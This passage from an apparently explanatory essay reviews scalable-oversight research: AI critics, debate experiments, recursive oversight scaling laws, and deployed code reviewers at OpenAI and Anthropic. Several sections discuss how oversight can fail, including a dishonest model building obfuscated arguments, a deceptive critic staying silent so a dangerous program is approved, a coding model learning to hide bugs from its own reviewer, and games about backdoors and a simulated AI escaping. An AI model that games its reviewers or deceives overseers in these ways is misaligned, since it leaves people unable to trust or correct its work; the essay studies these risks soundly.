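| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Unlike most participants in the later studies, people with the model did clearly better than either did alone. Their notes suggest that they managed this by checking its answers. They asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions, or they asked for a quotation and searched for it in the story. These checks could expose the kinds of mistakes the model made, such as errors in arithmetic and in long chains of reasoning. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, so participants would have less to correct.

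Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not, so they could learn which tactics worked. Each result comes from only four people, because the researchers dropped one of the five in each group for doing better alone than the model did. Participants could not reliably tell when they had succeeded. When their combined vote on an exam question showed the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

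### One adviser or two

If a person can't tell when an assistant is wrong, a second assistant with a reason to object might help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, one model argued for one answer while the judge questioned it, and the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time. The models could support their claims with quotations, which software checked against the story.

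| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full text of the story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Debate brought human judges close to the accuracy expected of people who had read the story, and the gain over a single consultant was statistically significant. Human judges were also better at knowing when they were right. Keeping only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

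Consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, is more familiar than debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Critic-assisted labeling is somewhere between consultancy and debate. The critic challenges the answer as a debater would, but there is no opponent to dispute its complaints, so a labeler who can't verify a complaint has only the critic's word for it.

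This could become a serious weakness as critics get better at persuasion. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when they heard two debaters, because the side with the right answer gained more from it, but less accurate when they heard a single consultant, because it helped wrong answers more. Training a critic on labelers' ratings also selects for whatever labelers find convincing. CriticGPT's training offered some protection, since the people rating its critiques knew about the inserted bug. When people don't understand the work, they can't insert flaws and be as sure of what a good critique should mention.

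The good results for debate depend heavily on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge could not refute it. In one of their tests, quotations alone helped model judges more than quotations with arguments. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind study also did best with evidence and no AI verdict. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing judges part of the text that the researchers had hidden, rather than from the debate itself.

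### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. They used nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic, science and images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

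On questions about an article they could not see, most judges did better with a debate than with no help. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when allowed to read the article, but a supervisor who has no source to read does not have that option.

On text questions without a hidden article, the advantage of debate over no help almost disappeared:

- GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gained a small but statistically significant amount.
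- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate than without one.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Debate still beat a single consultant on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues warn that this is a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore ran a comparison in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge could match that accuracy by always agreeing, without catching any mistakes.

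Judges with a single consultant were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reward the model's mistakes almost as much as its correct answers. When a second copy of the model had to argue for the other answer, judges caught many more mistakes but also wrongly rejected some correct answers. Their overall accuracy was therefore no better than with the consultant, and on some tasks it was worse.

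Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic problems, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. A better critic would not have helped in those cases, because the critique was already right. People would probably have followed some of these arguments more easily than the model judge did, but they will have the same problem when the arguments are hard enough.

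These models had no training in debate, and Kenton and colleagues thought judges might improve with practice too. A 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues partly supports this view. Training a critic alongside the answering model made a weak judge's verdicts more useful for training. This is the best evidence so far that a critic can help a judge supervise a stronger model, though the experiment used no human judges.

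### Adding more rounds

Recursive reward modeling depends on each round of help making judging easier. When Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers, adding critiques of critiques to the ordinary critiques lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points in three of four comparisons. These drops could easily be due to chance, but accuracy should have risen if the extra round had made judging easier.

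Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a whole series of overseers would succeed. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something, and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

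so an opponent rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. A model's rating as an overseer could differ from its rating as an opponent, and Engels and colleagues measured how each rose with the model's general ability.

Engels and colleagues then imagined a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 60%. Smaller steps are safer, but a developer needs more of them to reach the same target. They looked for the best number of steps when the final model was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer.

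| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in debate, so debate's much better figure overstates its advantage over the others. The backdoor game is the most relevant to code critics. Stronger models won it more often mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models, which makes the result less alarming.

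These numbers are not forecasts for critic-assisted labeling, because the overseers were models without critics, the opponents were instructed to deceive, and the multi-step results were projected from single games. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one overseer's mistake could carry over to the next. But it does show how reliable each step needs to be. A critic that helps in one round, as CriticGPT did, could still be far too unreliable to be the first of ten steps.

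### When the critic has the same blind spots

The plan for a series of critics also assumes that a critic can find mistakes that the model under review can't avoid. If both learned from the same data, they may share a misconception. The critic then won't flag the resulting mistakes, and a labeler who relies on it will take the lack of criticism as a sign that the work is sound.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence of this from tests without people. They gave a model two of its own answers to a question and asked it to criticize them and choose a final answer. When both answers were wrong, Google's Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 14% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B only 1% of the time. Further rounds of critique did not help. The researchers had left out questions that a model never answered correctly, so the models could sometimes get the remaining ones right. The two wrong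 answers may have misled the models, or the questions may have been especially hard. Both models are small and old by current standards, so a current critic's rates could be quite different.

Training can make shared blind spots more damaging. Suppose a model's programs contain 100 bugs, 80 of ordinary kinds and 20 from a misconception that the critic shares. The critic catches 90% of the ordinary bugs and 10% of the others, or 74 in all. If the model learns to stop making the mistakes the critic catches, 26 bugs remain, 18 of them from the misconception. At the same rates, the critic catches only about 9 of those 26, so its overall success rate falls from 74% to 35%. A developer who measured the critic only before training would miss this drop.

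Using a critic from a different company might help, to the extent that its training differed. Another remedy is to make the critic argue against the answer even when it has found nothing wrong. Kenton and colleagues' debates worked this way, and a copy of the same model often exposed a wrong answer that the model itself would have given. But each question had only two possible answers, so a debater assigned to argue against the wrong one was given the right one to defend. A critic reviewing a long program isn't given a correct version. If it had to object to everything, it would also invent many bugs.

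### False arguments without a false step

A critic may also detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to show where. Suppose a model argues that a bridge is safe by multiplying 100 estimates. Each estimate is 1% too favorable, well within the range engineers would accept. The result overstates the bridge's strength by a factor of 2.7 (1.01 to the 100th power). A critic could examine every step without finding one that a judge would reject.

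The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the general difficulty in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest model can make an argument so long and intricate that neither side can locate the error, even if the honest side can tell that the conclusion is false. The honest critic can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a critic could say the same about a sound argument of equal length, so the judge learns very little from the complaint. The judge would have some reason to distrust all long arguments, since an argument with 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of being right throughout. But this policy would also reject correct work that needs long reasoning, which is the kind of work that developers want superhuman models to do.

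In the bridge example, a critic with a better method could calculate the strength differently and get another result. The judge would then have to choose between the two calculations, which is harder than checking one faulty step. The hope that critiques are easy to check, and the complexity analogy that supports it, both depend on a flaw having a short demonstration.

Even ordinary errors can be hard to locate. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents several sets of long answers with expert-checked errors, which researchers can use to test whether a critic or judge finds them. In two of these sets, covering graduate-level science and mathematical theorems, even someone who had both the correct answer and the flawed one often could not tell exactly where the error was. When the datasets came out, leading models already matched or exceeded a cautious estimate of expert performance on most of them,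 so they are mainly useful for tests in which the judge is a weaker model.

### Choosing between research proposals

All of these tests use questions with an agreed answer. OpenAI planned for critics to help people supervise AI that does alignment research, where there is often no such answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge this kind of work. An Anthropic model wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one to the other. A model passes a pair if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher.

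The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other kinds of work evidently did not guarantee good judgment of proposals. The results are a poor guide to which model is better, because with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

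Part of the gap comes from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have chosen wrongly on most of these 18. On same-question pairs, models often favored the proposal that followed the question more closely, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Changing the instructions or training might fix much of this problem.

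The 77% for people should also be read with care, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers were likely to agree. Before any selection, researchers who scored the same proposals, spending about six minutes on each, agreed about which was better only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. After scoring, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, which is roughly what a good critic would let a labeler do. Across all the proposals, they agreed with people outside their discussion no more often afterwards (49%). Agreement rose only among those who were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%.

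*TASTE* does not test critic-assisted labeling, since no person judged a proposal with a model's help. A model that chooses badly between proposals might still notice a flaw that changes an expert's mind. The labels are also preferences, and nobody ran the experiments to see which proposals turned out better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 1,099 machine learning proposals, but its labels are reviewers' scores, so it has the same limitation. Still, *TASTE* is evidence against the idea that critics could soon make up for a supervisor's poor judgment of research. If models can't tell which proposals experts prefer, and experts often disagree among themselves, a labeler with a critic has no reliable source of judgment.

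Models do much better when an experiment settles the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, such as deception. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark decides whether a fix works, so a person's flawed judgment can't let an error through. The agents therefore made progress on alignment research without relying on a person to judge their work, which is the task critics are supposed to help with.

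### Proof checkers in mathematics

Baig and colleagues say that most efforts to automate research have concentrated in fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. In mathematics, the measure can be strict enough to replace the labeler's judgment of the reasoning. For example, if a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a model's proof of a theorem that no mathematician has proved, nobody needs a labeler with a critic to judge the proof.

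A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof has to be in a formal language, and nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The checker avoids both of the failures described above, because the model's misconceptions don't affect the check and long proofs are checked as reliably as short ones.

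People can safely accept a machine-checked proof even if they could not have found it. If specialists also read and understood the proof, that would support the claim that checking is easier than finding. But it would be weak evidence that a labeler with a critic could have reached the right verdict without the proof checker, because specialists are not ordinary labelers and the machine would already have confirmed the logic.

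Most of the work that labelers judge has no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can state formally what makes a research proposal promising or a summary fair, and even for software, a proof of correctness shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Critics can still make some faults easy to verify by producing something that a machine can check. For example, a labeler who could never find a fault in a huge program can run an input that the critic says will crash it. If the program crashes, the fault is real, however dishonest, persuasive or capable the critic is. If the critic reports no fault, the labeler still has to rely on how well the critic searched.

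## What happened when critics were deployed

OpenAI announced CriticGPT as a tool for labelers, but the critic it has since described in most detail helps software developers. A good deal of evidence now shows how developers respond to AI comments on their code, while there is almost none on whether labelers came to rely on critics.

### From labelers to developers

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labeling pipeline and planned to scale the work up. About a year and a half later, Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, wrote with colleagues that this kind of research had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

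This does not show that OpenAI abandoned its plan for labelers. Trębacz and colleagues were explaining why they had built a new tool for developers. Developers can ignore a slow or noisy critic, but a company can pay labelers to read every comment. OpenAI may have used critics in labeling, tried them and given up, or never finished the integration. Since the 2024 announcement, no lab appears to have said publicly that its labelers see a critic's comments before they judge an answer. Labs publish little about how they collect labels, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't use critics. But it means outsiders can't tell whether critics have improved any lab's labels.

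The problem that critics were meant to solve remains. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI post, describes reward models that learn from millions of human preference judgments and can pick up labeling artifacts and unintended biases, including a tendency to reward flattery.

### A reviewer that can run the code

The tool that OpenAI did deploy is part of Codex, its coding agent. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers normally check before merging them into the main version. It can search the whole project and run code, whereas CriticGPT read one short answer at a time and most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code.

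Suppose a developer changes a function to return an empty result instead of an error when it can't find a customer. The new lines may look fine, but if the billing code in another file relies on the error to stop a payment, the change will cause charges to nonexistent accounts. A reviewer with access to the project can find the billing code, and one that can run the project can confirm what happens.

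Trębacz and colleagues had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the project and the ability to run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for code review improved it further. But the grades are not fully reliable. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs.

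The team also prioritized precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of real problems the reviewer finds). They argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, so they accepted slightly lower recall to get comments developers would trust. Teams that use the reviewer can change this balance with written instructions, such as a request for stricter reviews of important code.

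### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being right. If it is, it saves the developer 60 minutes of repairs later. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. In minutes, the comment is worth

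0.7 × 60 − 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 27.5,

so the reviewer should make it. With only a 20% chance of being right, the comment would cost the developer 10 minutes on average, and the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance. If the bug would take ten hours to repair, the break-even point falls to about 4%, so a possible disaster is worth mentioning even when the reviewer is probably wrong. A comment about a typo in somebody's private notes may not be worth making even if it is certainly right.

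Checking a comment can take a long time. Trębacz recalled thinking that a comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes 60 minutes in the first example, even a comment that is certain to be right has no net benefit. A reviewer that follows the rule will therefore leave out many problems that are hard to verify, unless the stakes are high. This is sensible in a tool for busy developers, but a critic for work that people can't judge unaided would need to raise such problems and find ways to make them easier to check.

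### What developers do with the comments

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes.

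An edit shows that a developer thought a comment was worth acting on, but the comment may still be wrong. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed a developer who had seen people introduce problems by following AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense. Developers may also ignore a correct comment about something minor. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures, and the models that write the code were also improving.

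AI reviewers in general did less well in independent data. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. This measure is stricter than OpenAI's, which counts any edit that follows a comment. On a measure closer to OpenAI's, about 25% of AI reviews of human-written code led directly to a related change, compared with 48% of human reviews.

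The AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, and the human reviewers made 25,673. Multiplying these totals by the adoption rates gives similar numbers of adopted suggestions, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Developers therefore did not adopt about 73,000 of the AI suggestions, compared with about 11,000 of the human ones. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones.

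Anthropic's reviewer tries to avoid this by having a team of agents look for bugs and verify them before posting. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because an engineer may ignore a mistaken finding without marking it. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, about the same as six minutes of an engineer's time at $200 an hour.

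Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more informative result. In a retrospective analysis of bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs before they reached users. These were natural bugs that people had overlooked, and the CriticGPT study had no test set of that kind. Catching a third of them would be a substantial gain over the existing process, but Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the same reviews would have raised, and the comments would have helped only if engineers had acted on them.

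### Checks in training that bypass people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the code reviewer that developers use should be separate from the checks that score a model's code during training, because the two need opposite trade-offs. In training, false alarms don't take up developers' time, so an automated check can be over-sensitive in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring what the code is for. In real projects, specifications are often incomplete and conventions change, and a reviewer that misreads developers' intentions will lose their trust.

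A single checker could do both jobs badly. A model trained too hard to pass its checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users.

This separation matters for critic-assisted labeling because, in the original design, a person reviewed the critic's complaints before they could affect the reward. A labeler could discard a mistaken complaint, such as CriticGPT's objection to a file opened only for reading, but an automated check that made the same complaint would lower the program's score every time. An over-sensitive automated check therefore takes up little human time, but its consistent errors can still shape the model. OpenAI relies on automated checks to reduce errors at scale when it trains models to write code, which means that much of the checking in that training no longer involves a person.

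People can still influence the process through deployment. Trębacz said that developers' responses to comments offer extra training signals for recursive reward modeling. A developer who decides whether to act on a comment does much the same job as a labeler with CriticGPT, except that the developer is judging the comment. The developer's judgment may even be better than a hired labeler's, because the developer knows what the code is for and will be affected by the result. But it mostly covers problems the critic has raised, so people who build critics learn much less from it about what the critic missed.

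### Too much code, or code that is too hard to judge?

Reviewing 100,000 changes a day at 15 minutes each would take people 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 3,000 people. Trębacz therefore presents the reviewer as scalable oversight, and defines the goal as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. The reviewer also fits Shlegeris's view that oversight is mainly about getting better judgments from the same amount of human time.

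However, a developer can still usually check each comment. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The failure was easy to overlook but "obvious once pointed out", and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. The flaw was easier to check than to find. The example also fits the view of critics as quality control, since a competent person could have understood the whole problem.

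Newman and colleagues' survey at a large software company drew 2,590 usable responses. Of those who answered a question about verifying AI feedback, 28% said it was difficult or time-consuming at least half the time. The comments that take an hour to check therefore seem to be a minority, although developers who accept a comment too quickly may not notice how hard it is to verify.

Large code changes come closer to work that people can't judge unaided. Anthropic's reviewer finds issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and raises 7.5 issues on average. A developer can check each issue but may not have time to read the rest of the change, in which case the decision to merge depends partly on the reviewer having missed nothing serious.

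AI review has not clearly solved the problem of volume either. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had, if anything, slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. This is probably because overloaded developers are more inclined to try it, though the survey can't establish cause and effect. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but the time saved on each review evidently has not offset the growth in code.

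### A model that reviews its own work

The same underlying Codex model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues worry that it might learn to write code that gets past its own checks, deliberately or not. It may also overlook some of its mistakes for the same reason it made them.

One of their experiments gives some grounds for concern. They tested how many problems the current reviewer could find, with different amounts of compute, from a set that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the compute needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems, and extra compute mostly reduced false alarms. But it consistently found a smaller share of the problems in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and the share it found in Codex's code fell faster as they cut compute.

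Shared blind spots could explain this, as could a difference in the kinds of bugs that people and Codex leave behind. The test also can't fully measure blind spots, because it includes only problems that an AI reviewer had already found and so misses bugs that neither generation of the model can detect.

To watch for a model gaming its reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often the reviewer usefully flagged problems in code written by Codex and in code written by people. They found it similarly effective on both and concluded that oversight was not meaningfully weakening. The result is reassuring about the comments the reviewer makes, but much less so about the bugs it misses. If Codex learned to hide half its bugs, the reviewer would comment less often and the code would appear to have improved, but developers might still act on the same share of the comments. Counting the bugs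 found after merging would be a better test, though it would miss any that nobody finds.

Self-review is common elsewhere. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code the agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has an interest in the finding, sponsored the survey. In Zhong and colleagues' data, agents rarely reviewed agent-written code, but in 94% of the cases where they did, the agent was reviewing its own work.

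### When people stop checking

Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code, and might assume that code was safe to deploy once the reviewer had approved it. To gauge roughly how serious this issue is, the team monitors how often problems still slip through, and Trębacz described the issue as "not that prominent now". But the team can count only the problems that somebody notices, and subtle bugs in code that people have stopped checking may take a long time to show up.

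Some teams have gone further and made human review optional. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of the code by hand. Codex revises each change until all the AI reviewers approve it. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much code, waiting for a person delays the work more than correcting mistakes later does. He cautions that the approach may not work without similar investment in tools and structure, and that nobody yet knows how such a codebase will hold up over years.

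AI reviewers can also block changes by themselves. *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese news report by 龙 on a podcast interview, says that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, described an AI security scan that every change at OpenAI must pass and that automatically blocks any change it flags. Sottiaux, who co-wrote the 2025 post with Trębacz, expects AI to take over checks of correctness and security while people discuss what the code should do and whether it is worth writing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift for agents' actions, in which a separate agent approves or denies risky steps in place of the user.

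Human review of AI-written code is already patchy in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 59% of agent-written changes that received any review had recorded reviews only from agents. People may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment.

Even people who keep reviewing may become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents were improving during the study, which had no direct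 measure of code quality, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of the developers asked said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers suggested ways to deal with the other main problems of AI review, such as giving it project-specific instructions or telling it to write shorter comments, but they had no helpful strategy for over-reliance.

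## The charge that this work mainly advances capabilities

OpenAI's code reviewer helps developers merge more AI-written code. Some safety researchers would call this the natural result of research on critics, which they think mainly makes models more capable, regardless of intent. They have made three arguments: the research serves a purpose safety researchers should reject, its benchmarks measure general ability, and AI companies would do the useful parts anyway.

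### Helping AI do work that people can't judge

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling, makes the argument about purpose in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. A common example in the field is the "AI CEO", a system that runs a company and makes decisions no person could properly evaluate. Krueger thinks nobody should be trying to build one. He thinks developers should instead get AI to reliably do simpler tasks that people feel able to judge alone or with conventional tools, and should seek broad agreement against anything more ambitious. On this view, a method of supervising an AI CEO mainly helps people build something they shouldn't, so scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research".

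This is an objection to scalable oversight in the strict sense. Krueger does not object to a critic that double-checks work people can already judge, and the post's proposal for two safety filters relies on such a critic.

In the longest reply in the comments, one commenter argues instead that the danger depends much more on whether an AI is smart enough to run a company than on whether anybody employs it to do so. Suppose developers keep building smarter models but can train them only on tasks scored by real-world results, such as a company's reported profit. A model trained this way may learn to run the company well or to falsify the accounts. The commenter expects such training to end in catastrophe, and would rather have a norm against building ever larger models than one against supervising them on complex tasks. The commenter also thinks that making a model of a given size more useful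 could plausibly reduce the risk of deception, which is close to Leike's claim about eliciting a model's full ability.

A commenter defending the post replied that the two norms are compatible and that the training method matters, since developers who avoid reinforcement learning and tasks that reward acting in the world may not get agents for a long time. Another commenter doubted this, because a little extra software can turn even a system that only answers questions into an agent. The software prompts the system for the best action towards some goal, carries out the action, reports the result and repeats the process. The first commenter conceded that somebody else might well build this.

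Companies now train agents with reinforcement learning and sell them, so AI has not stayed limited to simple tasks by default. This makes the reply stronger than it was when the exchange took place, but it does not fully answer Krueger, who warns against relying on the argument that "if we don't, someone else will". There may be tipping points at which a few people's refusal changes what everyone else considers acceptable, and research that makes ambitious systems look manageable could make such a refusal less likely.

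Krueger's alternative has a similar problem. Krueger expects that making AI do simple things safely will require models that learn more from each example, because there won't be enough human labor otherwise. One commenter pointed out that this is capabilities research too. If both programs make models more capable, the choice between them depends on what else they achieve.

Krueger later added to the post that the main issue was a "chicken-and-egg" problem, more than the advance in capabilities. A developer might argue that a new system is safe because a safe assistant helped people supervise it, and that the assistant is safe because an earlier one helped people supervise it. The chain has to start with an assistant that people have good reason to trust, and Krueger doesn't think anyone has worked out how to build one.

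Recursive reward modeling begins with an assistant trained on work that people can evaluate, but its behavior on that work doesn't show how it will behave on work they can't. This problem is mild for the short programs that CriticGPT reviewed, because labelers could check its criticisms. It is serious for work that people can't evaluate, which is where critics would count as oversight in the strict sense. On such work, a deceptive critic could get a dangerous program approved by not commenting on it.

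### What a correlated benchmark can show

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, distrust arguments about purpose because equally plausible ones are available on both sides. One of the arguments they list as dubious is that scalable oversight is "late-stage" capabilities work, which removes an obstacle developers will meet once human labels stop being good enough. They propose measuring instead. Their title is their name for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, and their test is whether the models that do well on a safety benchmark are simply the models that do well on everything:

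1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that separates the models most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. Each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. A very small Qwen model got −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85.
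3. They compared the models' order on this score with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation.

For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbors have swapped places, the result is 90%.

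| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

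GPQA and QuALITY are the two benchmarks that researchers use in oversight experiments. QuALITY supplied the stories for Bowman and colleagues' study of people working with a chatbot and for Khan and colleagues' debates. Scores on both benchmarks correlate closely with training compute (77.2% for GPQA and 91.6% for QuALITY). Ren and colleagues conclude that both are really capabilities benchmarks, and that many oversight methods developed on them "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

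The first conclusion is well supported. If the principal component accounts for 71% of the variation, a typical ability test should have a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.71), so GPQA and QuALITY behave much like ordinary tests of ability. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. The correlations describe how models perform when they take these tests by themselves, but researchers running an oversight experiment use the tests' known answers to check whether a judge reached the right verdict. Debate made Khan and colleagues' human judges much more accurate, although no model had become better at QuALITY. QuALITY's correlation with general ability would have been the same if the debates had made the judges less accurate.

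Similarly, pupils' exam marks may largely reflect their general ability, but a school could still use the exam papers to test whether a new marking scheme helps inexperienced teachers spot wrong answers.

Ren and colleagues accept a version of this point when they discuss calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. They call the score highly misleading for comparing different models, but say it may effectively isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model. The same reasoning should apply to experiments that compare judges with and without help from the same model.

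The criticism does apply when the reported result is the accuracy of the model under supervision. If researchers train a model with a critic and its GPQA score rises by ten points, the result looks the same as if they had trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues say that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" in this way, for methods that reward a model's reasoning steps or improve its mathematics. A judge's accuracy can also rise just because the assistant is built on a stronger model, in which case the gain comes from general progress. The CriticGPT study tried to separate the effect of its training from that of general progress by estimating that the training was equivalent to using 30 times the pretraining compute. Someone who sees critic training as capabilities research could reply that, by this estimate, a big enough ordinary model would have caught as many inserted bugs without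 the special training.

### Would companies do it anyway?

After Shah called for more work on oversight methods, Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, argued in the discussion of Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide to research areas that such work changes little. In his view, if a method makes models more useful and is easy to find, AI companies will adopt it without help from people worried about safety. If it doesn't make models more useful, companies won't adopt it, because the evidence that it reduces risk will be too weak to persuade them. Roger had low confidence in this argument and later added that it was at least somewhat wrong.

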